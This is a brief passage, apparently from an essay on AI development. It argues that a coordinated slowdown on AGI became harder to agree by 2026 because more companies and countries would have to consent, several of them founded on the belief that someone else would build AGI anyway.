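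But the founders' reasoning also made an agreement harder to reach. In 2015, a slowdown mainly needed Google's consent. By 2026, it needed the consent of at least four American companies, and a longer slowdown would need China's too. Three of the four had entered the field because their founders thought somebody else was going to build AGI anyway.
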